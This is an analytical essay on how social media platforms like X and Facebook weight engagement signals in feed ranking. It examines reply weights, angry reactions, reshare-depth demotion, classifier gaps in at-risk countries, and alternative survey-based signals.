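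Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. For the values the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15, so it tended to favour posts expressing what people said mattered less to them. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and a second study found a similar gap (−0.20 and +0.04). Participants thought the algorithm mildly favoured their values, which suggests that asking users about their feed in general cannot replace examining the posts.

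Epstein and colleagues suspect that giving replies a high weight leads the feed to show people posts that don't match their values. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values well in both parties. The posts they replied to matched less, with correlations near zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who replies to object to a post may lead the system to show them more posts like it, and then object to those as well.

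This is plausible, but the data on replies are limited. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies with usable labels, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, and if that share applies to these 961 actions, the argument relies on about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

The difference between the parties has other possible explanations. The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and played down posts about caring and concern for others. If Republicans rate the first group more highly, they will look better served even without any replies. Across the platform, likes, reposts and replies also went to posts that better matched Republicans' values. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*,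 2026) that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with.

Some of the coverage went further than the paper. The 404 Media headline is about "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry, but the study did not measure anger, and a post can praise tradition calmly. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, only Democrats showed this pattern, and only in their replies. Likes and reposts, which made up over 90 per cent of engagement, went mostly to posts people agreed with. The earlier Twitter audit is much better evidence that ranking amplifies hostility. The X study adds a reason to suspect the weight given to replies in particular.

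### X's response

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in a post. Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies and named the reply prediction as the largest source of ragebait in people's feeds. Bier also wrote that X had known angry replies caused people to see more of the same. Bier had access to the internal data, so this statement probably supports Epstein and colleagues' explanation more strongly than their own 65 or so replies do.

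Bier also said that the problem no longer existed. He said that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies on friends' posts a "15x boost", which "reduced ragebait by [an] order of magnitude", or about 90 per cent. Epstein and colleagues had collected their feeds almost two years earlier, so both accounts could be true.

*X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026), published on 13 July, also confirms that X made a change of this kind. In the August code, though, the reply weight between people who follow each other is four times the usual one, not fifteen, so Bier's "15x" may loosely describe the 15 extra points. A predicted reply to a stranger's post still had ten times the weight of a predicted like. Strangers' posts would rank lower only because friends' posts ranked higher, so someone with few mutual followers might notice little change.

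There seems to be no outside evidence for the 90 per cent figure. Bier did not define ragebait or give any data, and no one appears to have independently audited the feed since July. The change could well have reduced angry exchanges between strangers, but it also raised the reward for arguments between people who know each other. Facebook's MSI formula also gave extra points for close connections, and divisive posts still did well under it.

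Repeating the Twitter audit on the current feed would test Bier's claim much better than reading the code. Mick reports that X strengthened the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December. But the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so relative to a like, the penalty fell from about 86 to 79. Even this ratio would not show what people see, because that also depends on the predictions and on which posts are available.

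### What a company can measure for itself

Platforms can run much stronger tests because they know which posts each person saw, can survey far more people, and can change the ranking for a random group of users. In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The New York Times reported in November of that year that posts with high reach were more likely to be rated "bad for the world".

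Asking people whether a post is good for the world can identify problems that asking what they want to see would miss. Someone may enjoy a furious attack on the other party and still think it does the world no good, and those were the posts that remained when Twitter feeds were re-ranked by stated preference. Partisans may also call a post bad for the world just because an opponent wrote it, so a company would need to compare answers from different sides. A link between reach and bad ratings also doesn't prove that the ranking caused the posts to spread, since people might have shared them just as widely in a chronological feed.

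Facebook's staff then tested the ranking directly by training a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world and demoting those posts for some users. Those users saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. The company then tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the material in place and did not reduce usage. According to a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, cited by Milli and colleagues, many companies also predict users' answers to questions about individual posts, and the answers usually correlate with other measures of harmful content.

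A company can also test the weight on replies without using a chronological baseline. It can score the same candidate posts, using the same predictions, once with the current weight and once with a lower one, then have people from both sides rate the hostility of the posts that appear in only one of the two feeds. If the posts that appear only under the current weight are no more hostile than those that appear only under the lower one, the reply weight is probably not the cause, and the company should look at its other signals or at how it finds candidates.

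## Deciding which posts, places and times the change covers

A platform that cuts engagement weights only where they do harm has to decide where the cut applies. It can choose by topic, by country or language, by period, by part of the product or by each user's own choice, and in practice it will probably combine several of these. Facebook combined topic, country and part of the product when it tested a new ranking for political posts. According to Meta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021), the company extended the tests to more countries in October 2021 and to Facebook Watch, its video section, that December.

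### Topic, and what a classifier gets wrong

A platform can choose which posts the change covers by topic. This matches the contrast between politics and sport in the model by Germano and colleagues, and Facebook did it in 2020 when it changed its ranking of civic and health posts. Choosing by topic also limits the downsides, since most posts aren't political and keep their old scores.

Topic is an imperfect proxy for destructive conflict. A rule that covers civic content could miss BuzzFeed's divisive list about white people, which looks like humour, and would cover a notice of polling hours, which starts no fights. A large platform would also need a classifier to sort posts by topic.

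Suppose that users publish a million posts, of which 30,000 are civic. A classifier finds 60 per cent of the civic posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The change then covers 18,000 civic posts and misses 12,000. It also affects 9,700 of the 970,000 posts that are not civic.

The table adds two weaker classifiers, like those a company might have in a language with little training data. All the figures are illustrative.

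| Classifier | Civic posts covered | Civic posts missed | Other posts affected | Civic share of covered posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 18,000 | 12,000 | 9,700 | 65% |
| Finds 20%, wrongly flags 1% | 6,000 | 24,000 | 9,700 | 38% |
| Finds 20%, wrongly flags 3% | 6,000 | 24,000 | 29,100 | 17% |

Because a wrongly flagged post loses only some points, a platform can set its classifier loosely, accepting more wrong flags in order to find more civic posts. Missed posts are a bigger problem, especially when they come mostly from one side. If one community in a country writes in the language of the first row and its rival in the language of the second, the first community's politicians will still be rewarded for provocation on 40 per cent of their posts, and the second community's on 80 per cent.

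Platformer's *The tier list* reports that Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia in 2020, the year war broke out in northern Tigray, and that staff expected building one to take about a year in any priority country. *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (Ndegwa and Smith, 2021) says that by November 2021 Facebook could automatically detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo. Facebook had human reviewers for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, but Ndegwa and Smith list no automatic detection for it. A weight reduction with the same language coverage would have applied to Amharic posts but not to Tigrinya ones.

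Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, also reports that the algorithm covered two of six languages spoken in Ethiopia. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) gives the total number as 85. Vocabulary also changed during the war. Tigrayans told Amnesty International that they often saw Facebook users call them "daytime hyenas", a phrase that a classifier trained on older posts might well not recognise as political.

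### Country, period, product and user choice

A setting applied to a whole country needs no classifier, so it can work in any language on the first day of a crisis, but someone still has to choose the countries. At the end of 2019, Facebook sorted countries into tiers for protecting elections, with Brazil, India and the United States at the top. Most countries were in the bottom tier, where staff intervened only if moderators referred something to them. Platformer found that the criteria for sorting countries were neither public nor open to outside review.

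The company also has to decide whether to apply the change by the author's country or the reader's. If it goes by the author's, posts from people abroad keep the old weights and can go on inflaming a war in their home country. If it goes by the reader's, the change covers posts from abroad, but only in the feeds of people inside the country. Applying the change by language would cover emigrants too, but for English or Arabic it would also affect many countries that are at peace.

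Applying the change only in the weeks when the risk is highest confines its drawbacks to those weeks. Meta's *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* (2021) describes stronger demotion of probable hate speech before elections and during unrest in India, Myanmar and Ethiopia. People also post more about politics in such weeks, so a larger share of the posts that topic classifiers select are civic. If civic posts rise from 30,000 to 100,000 in a million, the best classifier in the table covers 60,000 of them and wrongly affects 9,000 others, which raises the civic share of the posts it covers from 65 to 87 per cent.

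It makes sense to test a change in one part of the product first, since the main feed, video section and group recommendations may all use different rankings. But a change that stays limited to one part is easy to get around. A politician whose posts lose reach in the main feed can publish the same attack as a video if the video section's ranking still favors comments and shares.

Letting users choose the weights spares the company from deciding what is political or which countries are dangerous. But the people who most enjoy a fight are probably the least likely to turn the engagement weights down. The default setting may matter more than the option to change it. If the lower weights are the default, most of the audience remains covered and anyone who objects can turn them off.

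### Levers that ignore the topic

In 2021, a Facebook team planned to test ranking changes that would work without a topic classifier. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed the team's memo, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, to Congress, along with other internal documents. Gizmodo published the memo after independent experts reviewed it, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin explain in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*.

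The team worked on violence in what Facebook called at-risk countries. In many of them, the civic classifier found too few civic posts, and fact-checking and other classifiers also had gaps. The team also thought that a general change to how posts spread would be easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. It wrote that such changes had caught more potentially dangerous content than other methods during crises in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

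Reshare-depth demotion reduces the distribution of everything at a reshare depth of 2 or more, whatever its subject. If someone reshares a friend's post, that reshare has a depth of 1, and if a third person reshares the reshare, the depth is 2. Leaked figures, which Social Media Today quotes from the newsletter Big Technology, help explain why the demotion starts there. Views after two reshares made up 38 per cent of all views of misinformation in link posts and 65 per cent in photos, compared with about 20 per cent of views of content from Pages, the public profiles of organisations and celebrities.

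Those figures are about false posts rather than hostile ones. A hostile Page with many followers can also reach them without a chain. In October 2021, an Ethiopian Page with over 50,000 followers posted accusations against Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, with his photograph and the name of his neighbourhood. Amnesty International reports that commenters called for violence against him. He was later killed. The Page's followers could have seen those posts directly, at a depth of 0, where the demotion has no effect.

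Whether a reshare speed limit applies depends on how fast a post moves down the chain of reshares. According to a USA Today reporter's email, published by former Facebook engineer Alec Muffett, the version in the leaked documents slowed reshares at depth 2 or more if they were travelling faster than 85 per cent of similar content. This limit would slow fast-moving good news but miss a slow rumour. If Facebook kept recalculating the threshold speed, the limit would also affect roughly the same share of reshares on a quiet day as during a riot.

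The team's other option was to remove downstream MSI from the ranking of all posts, not just civic and health posts. Of the three options, only this one reduces an engagement weight. The other two demote posts because of how they spread.

The test was to run for a month in most of the highest-priority at-risk countries, excluding the United States. The three test conditions would together include 3 per cent of users, and the control group another 1 per cent. The team planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and the number of sessions.

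The memo sets out a plan for an experiment, and no results seem to have become public. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite it in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as evidence that reducing the influence of predicted reshares can reduce inflammatory content in at-risk countries. The memo supports this only with statements about earlier launches, and gives no figures for them. A colleague pointed out in the comments that the linked data on reshare depth and misinformation covered only the United States. The reply was that depth demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia had reduced inflammatory content, and that the experiment would provide "more robust data".

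The test might also have understated the effects, because only 3 per cent of users were subject to any of the levers and nearly every reshare chain would have formed as before. Facebook did keep using depth demotion, at least in Ethiopia, where Ndegwa and Smith confirmed in November 2021 that it was still reducing content shared by a chain of two or more people.

Some staff doubted that ignoring the content made sense. In notes from late 2020, collected in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a departing employee wrote the value model as

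V = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)

Roughly, "upstream" is the engagement expected from the person who sees the post, and "downstream" is the engagement expected further along the chain. An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁ for posts that a classifier flags as harmful. Lowering γ₂ penalises any post likely to spread, whether or not it is harmful. The employee argued that lowering γ₂ leaves more harmful posts in the feed than targeted demotion does for the same loss of engagement.

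The employee also expected engineers to work around the change. Facebook still seemed to count downstream engagement in full when it evaluated experiments, so a team could get credit for a new signal that brought the suppressed posts back. A company that lowers a weight should therefore also change how it judges later experiments.

A colleague replied that Facebook's detection of misinformation and similar harms was often "awful", so the company could not just strengthen its targeted demotions. The disagreement is mostly about how good the classifier is. Targeting should reduce engagement less for the same benefit when the classifier works well. But if it finds only one civic post in five, or no classifier exists, a change that applies to posts on every topic may be the only option available in time.

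Such measures still need a threshold. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) models a "virality circuit breaker", which stops a post from getting more than a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approves it. In the model, a limit of 100 lastingly reduced engagement with anti-vaccine content, but limits of 500 and 1,000 did not. A limit of 100 would also stop many harmless posts and give moderators a lot of work.

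### Whose posts lose reach

A rule that ignores politics can still affect one party more than another. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, tracked about a billion posts that American adults reshared around the 2020 election. They estimate that about 1 per cent of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation, and the people who spread it tended to be older and more conservative. Misinformation relied more than other posts on long chains of reshares between users. A limit on the length of reshare chains would therefore probably reduce the reach of some conservative networks more than that of other networks, though the study doesn't show that conservatives' posts in general travel through longer chains.

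Unequal effects of this kind don't prove that a rule is unfair, since the groups may behave differently. But they can lead to accusations of bias, and fear of such accusations can be enough to stop a change. According to the leaked notes, Facebook's decision-makers vetoed changes to group recommendations in July 2020 because the loss of reach might prompt accusations of "shadow-banning" or political bias before the election.

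Muffett worries about the risk to protest movements, calling viral speech the online form of freedom of assembly and questioning whether the world would have learned of American police brutality without ranked feeds. This criticism applies more to demoting posts by reshare depth than to lowering the weight on comments. In González-Bailón and colleagues' data, the average Page had about 18,000 followers and the average user 495 friends. A government ministry can reach its followers directly, while a new movement may depend on strangers passing its posts along. Limiting long reshare chains therefore favours those who already have an audience. A platform testing such a limit should measure the effect on small opposition and community groups separately, because an overall fall in inflammatory content could hide their losses.

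Limits aimed at a topic can be just as uneven. Cameron and colleagues list an internal Facebook warning that restrictions and demotions were disproportionately affecting posts about Palestine.

People also disagree about what counts as political. In 2019, an anti-abortion Page called Live Action posted a video about whether abortion is ever medically necessary, and a fact-checker rated its claim false. After Republican senators complained, Facebook reclassified the video as ineligible for fact-checking. The video could reasonably count as health content, political content or both. If the two categories had different engagement weights, its classification would also affect how far it spread. Treating civic and health posts alike, as Facebook did in 2020, avoids that dispute, but someone still has to decide whether posts about crime, schools or religion are civic. A broad, published definition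 would at least make it harder to change what counts as civic to satisfy a powerful complainant.

### An emergency switch or a permanent rule

Meta's *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) makes a reasonable case for temporary measures. Limiting how often people can forward messages slows useful information as well as rumours, and stronger demotion also reduces the reach of posts the software has misclassified. Meta says it therefore turns such measures off once the signals it tracks return to normal and it judges that the danger has passed.

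It is hard to know when emergency measures can safely end. After the American election of November 2020, Facebook withdrew many of its own. By the time it tried to restore them, a mob was storming the Capitol, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power* (2021), a reprint of Washington Post reporting. Facebook said it had always expected the risk to last until the inauguration in January.

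González-Bailón and colleagues found a matching pattern in the spread of misinformation. Views of widely reshared false posts fell almost to zero just before election day, jumped the day after and rose again in December, when Facebook was withdrawing the measures. But the decline had begun in July, well before the main emergency period. Facebook also took many steps at once, and Meta did not give the academic authors the further details they requested. Moderation as a whole seems to have made a large difference, but the data are not evidence that any single measure did. Widely reshared political posts also became about 70 per cent less common between July and December, so if the measures were responsible, they suppressed many ordinary political posts too.

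A permanent rule doesn't require anyone to predict a riot, and it gives politicians time to learn that provocation no longer helps them. They have little reason to change how they write if the old weights will return in a few weeks. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, has called for a permanent limit on resharing. It wants Facebook to remove the reshare button after two levels of sharing, though people could still copy and paste.

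A permanent speed limit would slow harmless posts every day of the year. Muffett remembers alarms going off at Facebook when Brazil scored a goal in the year it hosted the World Cup, and wonders what an automatic limit would have done to the celebrations. A permanent rule makes more sense for a mild change, such as lower weights on comments and shares for civic posts, because mistakes do little harm. Reshare-depth demotion and speed limits are better kept for emergencies in places without a decent classifier. Meta now has a Crisis Policy Protocol for designating crises and choosing responses. For measures this broad, it should also publish in advance the conditions for turning them off.

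## Choosing which signals to reduce and by how much

Platforms predict dozens of user actions, so a plan to reduce engagement weights on civic posts has to specify which ones it covers. The actions differ mainly in how well they indicate approval.

### How well each signal indicates approval

A like is the closest thing to a vote in favour that most platforms collect. In the 2024 study of X by Epstein and colleagues, the posts people liked matched their values much better than the posts they replied to. But partisans who like an insult aimed at the other side do approve of it, so ranking by likes alone would still reward such insults, as ranking by stated preference did in the Twitter audit. Relying on likes should therefore reduce the spread of posts that annoy their readers more than the spread of posts that please one side.

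Comments range from congratulations to abuse, and a single weight counts them all equally. The leaked Facebook documents listed by Cameron and colleagues include a plan to exclude bullying, engagement bait and spammy comments from MSI, and a discussion of whether comments consisting of a sticker should count for less. Such exclusions remove some of the worst comments from the total, but a hundred civil corrections under a false claim about immigrants would still push the claim up the feed. Detecting bullying also requires a classifier, which would work better in some languages than others, as a classifier for civic posts does.

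A reshare is as ambiguous as a comment, and it also shows the post to new people, whatever the sharer thought of it. X distinguishes a plain repost from a quote, in which the user adds remarks, often to mock the original. Quotes are more ambiguous than plain reposts, yet according to Antipov, X gave quotes a weight of 5 and plain reposts a weight of 1 in August 2026. Copying a post's link had a higher weight than either, though X cannot see what the user wrote when pasting it into a group chat. Limits on reshare depth slow the spread of such posts later on, but the ranking formula still rewards posts for being shared.

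Time spent requires no decision from the user. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that ranking by such passive behaviour amplifies trashy posts that people can't help staring at but would never retweet. Time spent also depends on how long a text or video is. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri write in their essay for the same institute that time spent is a major signal on TikTok and that YouTube's system predicts it. A platform built around video would therefore find it much harder to give up than Facebook, which reduced its importance in 2018.

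An angry reaction shows what the user feels more clearly than any of these, but it doesn't make clear who the user is angry at. Someone who reacts angrily to a report of a bribe is probably angry at the official who took it, while someone who reacts angrily to an ethnic slur may be angry at the person who posted it.

### What happens when the weights fall to zero

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 15 and a reshare at 30. These numbers are illustrative. Post A is a hostile post about politics, post B is an informative one, and post C is a family photo.

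| Post | Chance of like | Chance of comment | Chance of reshare | Original score | Comments and reshares at zero for civic posts | Civic scores then multiplied by 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hostile civic | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B, informative civic | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| C, family photo | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Post A initially ranks first even though it is the least liked of the three. Its likes contribute only 0.05 of its 1.25 points, while comments and reshares contribute 0.60 each. Setting the comment and reshare weights to zero for civic posts moves B above A, as intended. But both now rank far below the photo, which still earns points for comments and reshares. In a feed with thousands of candidates, the user might see neither political post, even though the platform only wanted to change which ones come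 first.

Rescaling can prevent this. The two civic posts scored a total of 1.65 before the change and 0.15 after it, so multiplying civic scores by 11 restores the total. B now leads with 1.10, followed by A with 0.55 and the photo with 0.44.

This overcorrects slightly. Originally one civic post ranked above the photo, and now both do, so the top of the feed has more politics than before even though the total score has only been restored. Any multiplier between 4.4 and 8.8 would put B first, C second and A last. Narayanan similarly notes that the multiplier of 2 to 4 that Twitter gave paying subscribers in 2023 did not mean two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other. A company should therefore choose its multiplier by testing how often people see civic posts, not by adding up scores.

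The platform could also avoid the multiplier by keeping the positions that civic posts held under the old formula and changing only which civic post fills each one. In this example, A and B would swap places. The share of politics in the feed would stay the same. The drawback is that the old formula, which favors posts that draw comments, would still determine how much politics each person gets.

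Rescaling also makes classifier mistakes more serious. With a multiplier of 11, the family photo would go from 0.44 to 0.88 if the classifier mistook it for politics, because its likes alone would count eleven times. If the classifier missed A, that post would keep its original 1.25 and rank above even the rescaled B. One of the main reasons to reduce weights instead of removing posts was that misclassification would do little harm, and a large multiplier gives up part of that advantage.

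### Shrinking, capping and subtracting

In this example, halving the comment and reshare weights on civic posts lowers A to 0.65 and B to 0.25 but leaves the order of the three posts unchanged. At a tenth of the original weights, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.13, so both rank below the photo, but the hostile post (A) still ranks above the informative one (B). B overtakes A only when the weights fall below one-eighteenth of their original values.

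The photo, however, overtakes A when the weights fall to about a third. Between a third and an eighteenth, the platform takes the full loss of political content without improving which political post comes first. Posts with closer starting scores would change places sooner, so a real feed would show some benefit from a smaller cut. But wherever comments and reshares make up most of the score, reducing their weights tends to push political content down before it improves the order of political posts.

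Another option is to cap the points that comments and reshares can together add to a post, say at 0.30. B earns exactly 0.30 from them, so its score stays at 0.40, while A's drops from 1.25 to 0.35. If the cap applies to every post regardless of topic, the photo, C, also drops, from 0.44 to 0.38, and the order becomes B, C, A. Such a cap needs neither a civic classifier nor rescaling, which makes it attractive for countries where the classifier is poor.

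The example makes the cap look better than it is, because 0.30 happens to be the right level. If the cap were 0.60, A would still lead with 0.65. Authors also have a reason to provoke people until they reach the cap. And a post that starts a long and useful discussion gets no more credit than one that barely reaches the cap.

Still, Facebook's experience suggests that some limit on very large scores is worth having. According to Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, Facebook could halve the score of a post it thought was bad, which was usually enough to push it well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. A cap on how much comments and reshares could add to a score would probably have prevented some of these cases.

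The most aggressive option is to subtract points for predicted anger. Suppose A has a 3 per cent chance of an angry reaction and B a 0.5 per cent chance, and the platform gives anger a weight of −40 while leaving the other weights alone. A's score falls by 1.20 points to 0.05, and B's falls by 0.20 points to 0.20. Both again rank below the photo, but B, the informative post, ranks above A.

Now suppose B reports a minister taking bribes, and readers are as likely to click the angry face under it as under A. B also loses 1.20 and ends at −0.80, below the hostile post. According to JOPR, a post on X whose negative predictions outweigh its positive ones gets a score in a narrow band just above zero, behind every other post. Under a rule like that, a true report of corruption could disappear from most feeds because it made people angry.

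X gives negative weight to muting or blocking the author, reporting the post and clicking "not interested". These actions are better evidence than anger that a reader objects to the post, because a reader who is furious about the bribe has no reason to block the newspaper that reported it. Organised opponents could abuse these signals, though X has limited this. Antipov notes that a negative action mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts only if the post appeared in the home feed of the person who took the action. A group that shares a link and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on its ranking. But partisans who routinely block the other side will presumably see less of it, including its reasonable members, and a higher penalty would strengthen that effect.

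### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", to the like button. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports that from 2017 the ranking algorithm gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Posts with many reactions tended to keep people engaged. The company also reasoned that someone who picked an emoji had probably felt more than someone who tapped "like", because it took an extra step. Facebook kept the same ratio in MSI in 2018.

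This reasoning is flawed because strong feeling is not the same as approval. Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike. One employee, playing devil's advocate, asked whether the fivefold weight on reactions would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed. Another warned that it could favour spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

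Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero about three years after setting it to five. Before that, in 2020, it began using the predicted probability of anger to reduce the influence of angry reactions on ranking. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri cite the leaked note on this earlier change as evidence that misinformation and graphic content fell. Nieman Lab reports that setting the weight to zero gave users less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", without changing their level of activity on Facebook.

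Nieman Lab concludes that there was no trade-off. That seems right for the angry reaction, but it doesn't follow that other engagement weights can be cut to zero without one. Under MSI, a significant comment counted six times as much as a reaction, so a post that made people angry enough to comment could lose all its points for angry reactions and still keep most of its score. The change may have succeeded so easily partly because angry reactions contributed little to scores. The published accounts also don't include the size of the reductions, so it is hard to compare them with the effect of Facebook's later decision to remove predicted comments and shares from the ranking of political posts.

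Some staff defended anger as useful for protest. People who live under a corrupt government have good reason to be angry, and may organise through posts that make others angry. This is a strong argument against subtracting points for angry reactions, as the bribery example shows. It is a much weaker argument against giving them a weight of zero, which only stops them from counting in a post's favour. A protest post can still rise through comments, reshares and the other reactions.

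The argument regains some force, though, if a platform also sets the weight of comments and reshares to zero for civic posts. That leaves only likes, and few people will "like" a video of police beating a demonstrator, so a cheerful campaign photo would easily outrank it. Ignoring angry reactions or comments may be defensible on its own, but ignoring both can favour pleasant political posts over serious ones unless the platform finds another way to recognise posts that matter to people.

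Facebook also went beyond neutrality. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post that the company was working to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with "a disproportionate amount of angry reactions". This penalizes anger, so the protest argument fully applies.

### The weights X has published

Narayanan describes Twitter's March 2023 release as the first time a major platform had published its formula for weighting engagement. Twitter published the weights separately from the code because it adjusted them so often. In the first version, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets and a reply that the tweet's author answered as 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A predicted reply therefore weighed 54 times as much as a predicted like.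 Twitter soon halved the reply weight, which lowered the ratio to the 27 that Epstein and colleagues cite.

For the next three years, outsiders had little information beyond those numbers. In January 2026, X released new code built around a model based on Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that Musk promised an update every four weeks. But the working weights were still missing in May, when OpenTweet, a software vendor, was giving its readers the 2023 figures and saying that the new system learned its weights instead of having people set them. The August release, however, included a configuration file full of fixed numbers.

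The table compares the revised 2023 weights with those that Antipov and JOPR give for August 2026. The negative 2023 weights come from OpenTweet, and the others from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

| Predicted action | 2023, revised | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for original posts between mutual followers) |
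| Reply that the author answers | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" or "show less" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

A reply to a stranger now counts as much as 10 likes, down from 27. The 75 points for a reply that the author answers are also gone, at least from the list in Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). Those points rewarded conversation, whether the author was answering a question or trading insults with a critic. Between people who follow each other, however, a predicted reply had 40 times the weight of a like in August, a higher ratio than in the revised 2023 file. By December the ratio had fallen to about 28, but only because X had raised the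 weight of a like.

X has moved in the opposite direction on time spent. The 2023 formula appears not to have counted how long a user paused on a tweet, which Narayanan approved of. In August 2026, each second a user was predicted to spend on a post added 0.004 points. The formula counted these seconds for every post, and 12.5 of them added as much as a 10 per cent chance of a like. JOPR warns that the real contribution depends on how the model scales its predictions. Mick reports that the December code also has a bonus of 0.385 for clicking into a post and staying at least ten seconds. If time is the hardest signal to use safely, these changes are a step backwards.

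Comparing weights like this is of limited use because each weight partly compensates for how rare the action is. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, repeats Business Insider's interpretation that the algorithm now focuses mainly on shares, but a high weight on copying links adds little to most scores if people seldom copy them. The average number of points each signal adds to political posts and to other posts would be more useful than the weights themselves for deciding which weight to cut, but X has not published these averages.

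Outsiders may struggle to work out which signals to reduce and by how much. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, telling TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company. But Antipov reports that X supplies synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for such experiments, which probably can't reproduce the ranker's predictions for real posts about an election. Several Slashdot commenters also objected that nobody can check whether the public code is what X runs.

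The releases at least show how X adjusts a weight. In Mick's record, X raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click four times between August and December, by exactly 10 per cent the first two times and by less after that. Small steps are sensible for tuning a weight that is already roughly right, but they could mislead a company that wants to stop rewarding hostile comments. A few cuts of 10 per cent may lower political posts as a group long before they change which of those posts come first. The company might then conclude that the idea doesn't work, even though it never tried a large enough cut while restoring the points those posts lost.

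## Choosing what to rank by instead

A platform that stops counting comments and reshares on political posts needs another way to rank them. Ranking by likes would still reward insults to the other side, because partisans like them, and would still give the most active users the most influence. A good replacement has to indicate whether a post was worth seeing, and the platform needs a value for every post, including new ones.

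Much of what is publicly known about the alternatives comes from a one-day workshop of 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and an institute. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the workshop's conclusions and the public evidence for each. Many of the conclusions depend on what staff of unnamed platforms said, often without figures. The authors also believe that platforms underuse these signals, and two of them, Stray and Iyer, helped write the 2023 proposal. The paper is still the best available account of industry practice.

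### Asking users about single posts

In what the workshop called an item-level survey, a platform asks a small random sample of users about one post each, for example whether it was "worth your time". The main advantage of random selection is that even someone who comments fifty times a day can't volunteer for the survey, so enthusiasts and organised groups have little chance to dominate the answers. Five of the seven platforms used such surveys. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use as ranking signals "far from pervasive", so the workshop may have attracted companies that were already interested.

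Very few posts get enough answers to be ranked by those answers directly. The platform therefore trains a model on the answers it has, using features of the post, the user and past engagement, to predict how each user would answer about each post. The prediction then becomes another term in the value model.

These predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4 per cent of the variation. That can still be useful to a platform with thousands of posts to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the top 1 per cent of posts by prediction will have true scores that average about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. Perfect predictions would give 2.67, so the platform gets about a fifth of the possible benefit. Milli and colleagues avoided this loss when they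 re-ranked Twitter feeds by stated preference, because they had people's real answers. Several platforms also found that one model worked better on some subjects than others, so a company that wants to rank political posts this way should collect extra answers about politics.

The wording of survey questions matters a great deal. Workshop participants had often found that users answer quite differently when asked whether a post angered them and when asked whether it would anger others. Users also rarely give anything below 4 on a five-point scale. To spread the answers out, YouTube used a scale with four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable option.

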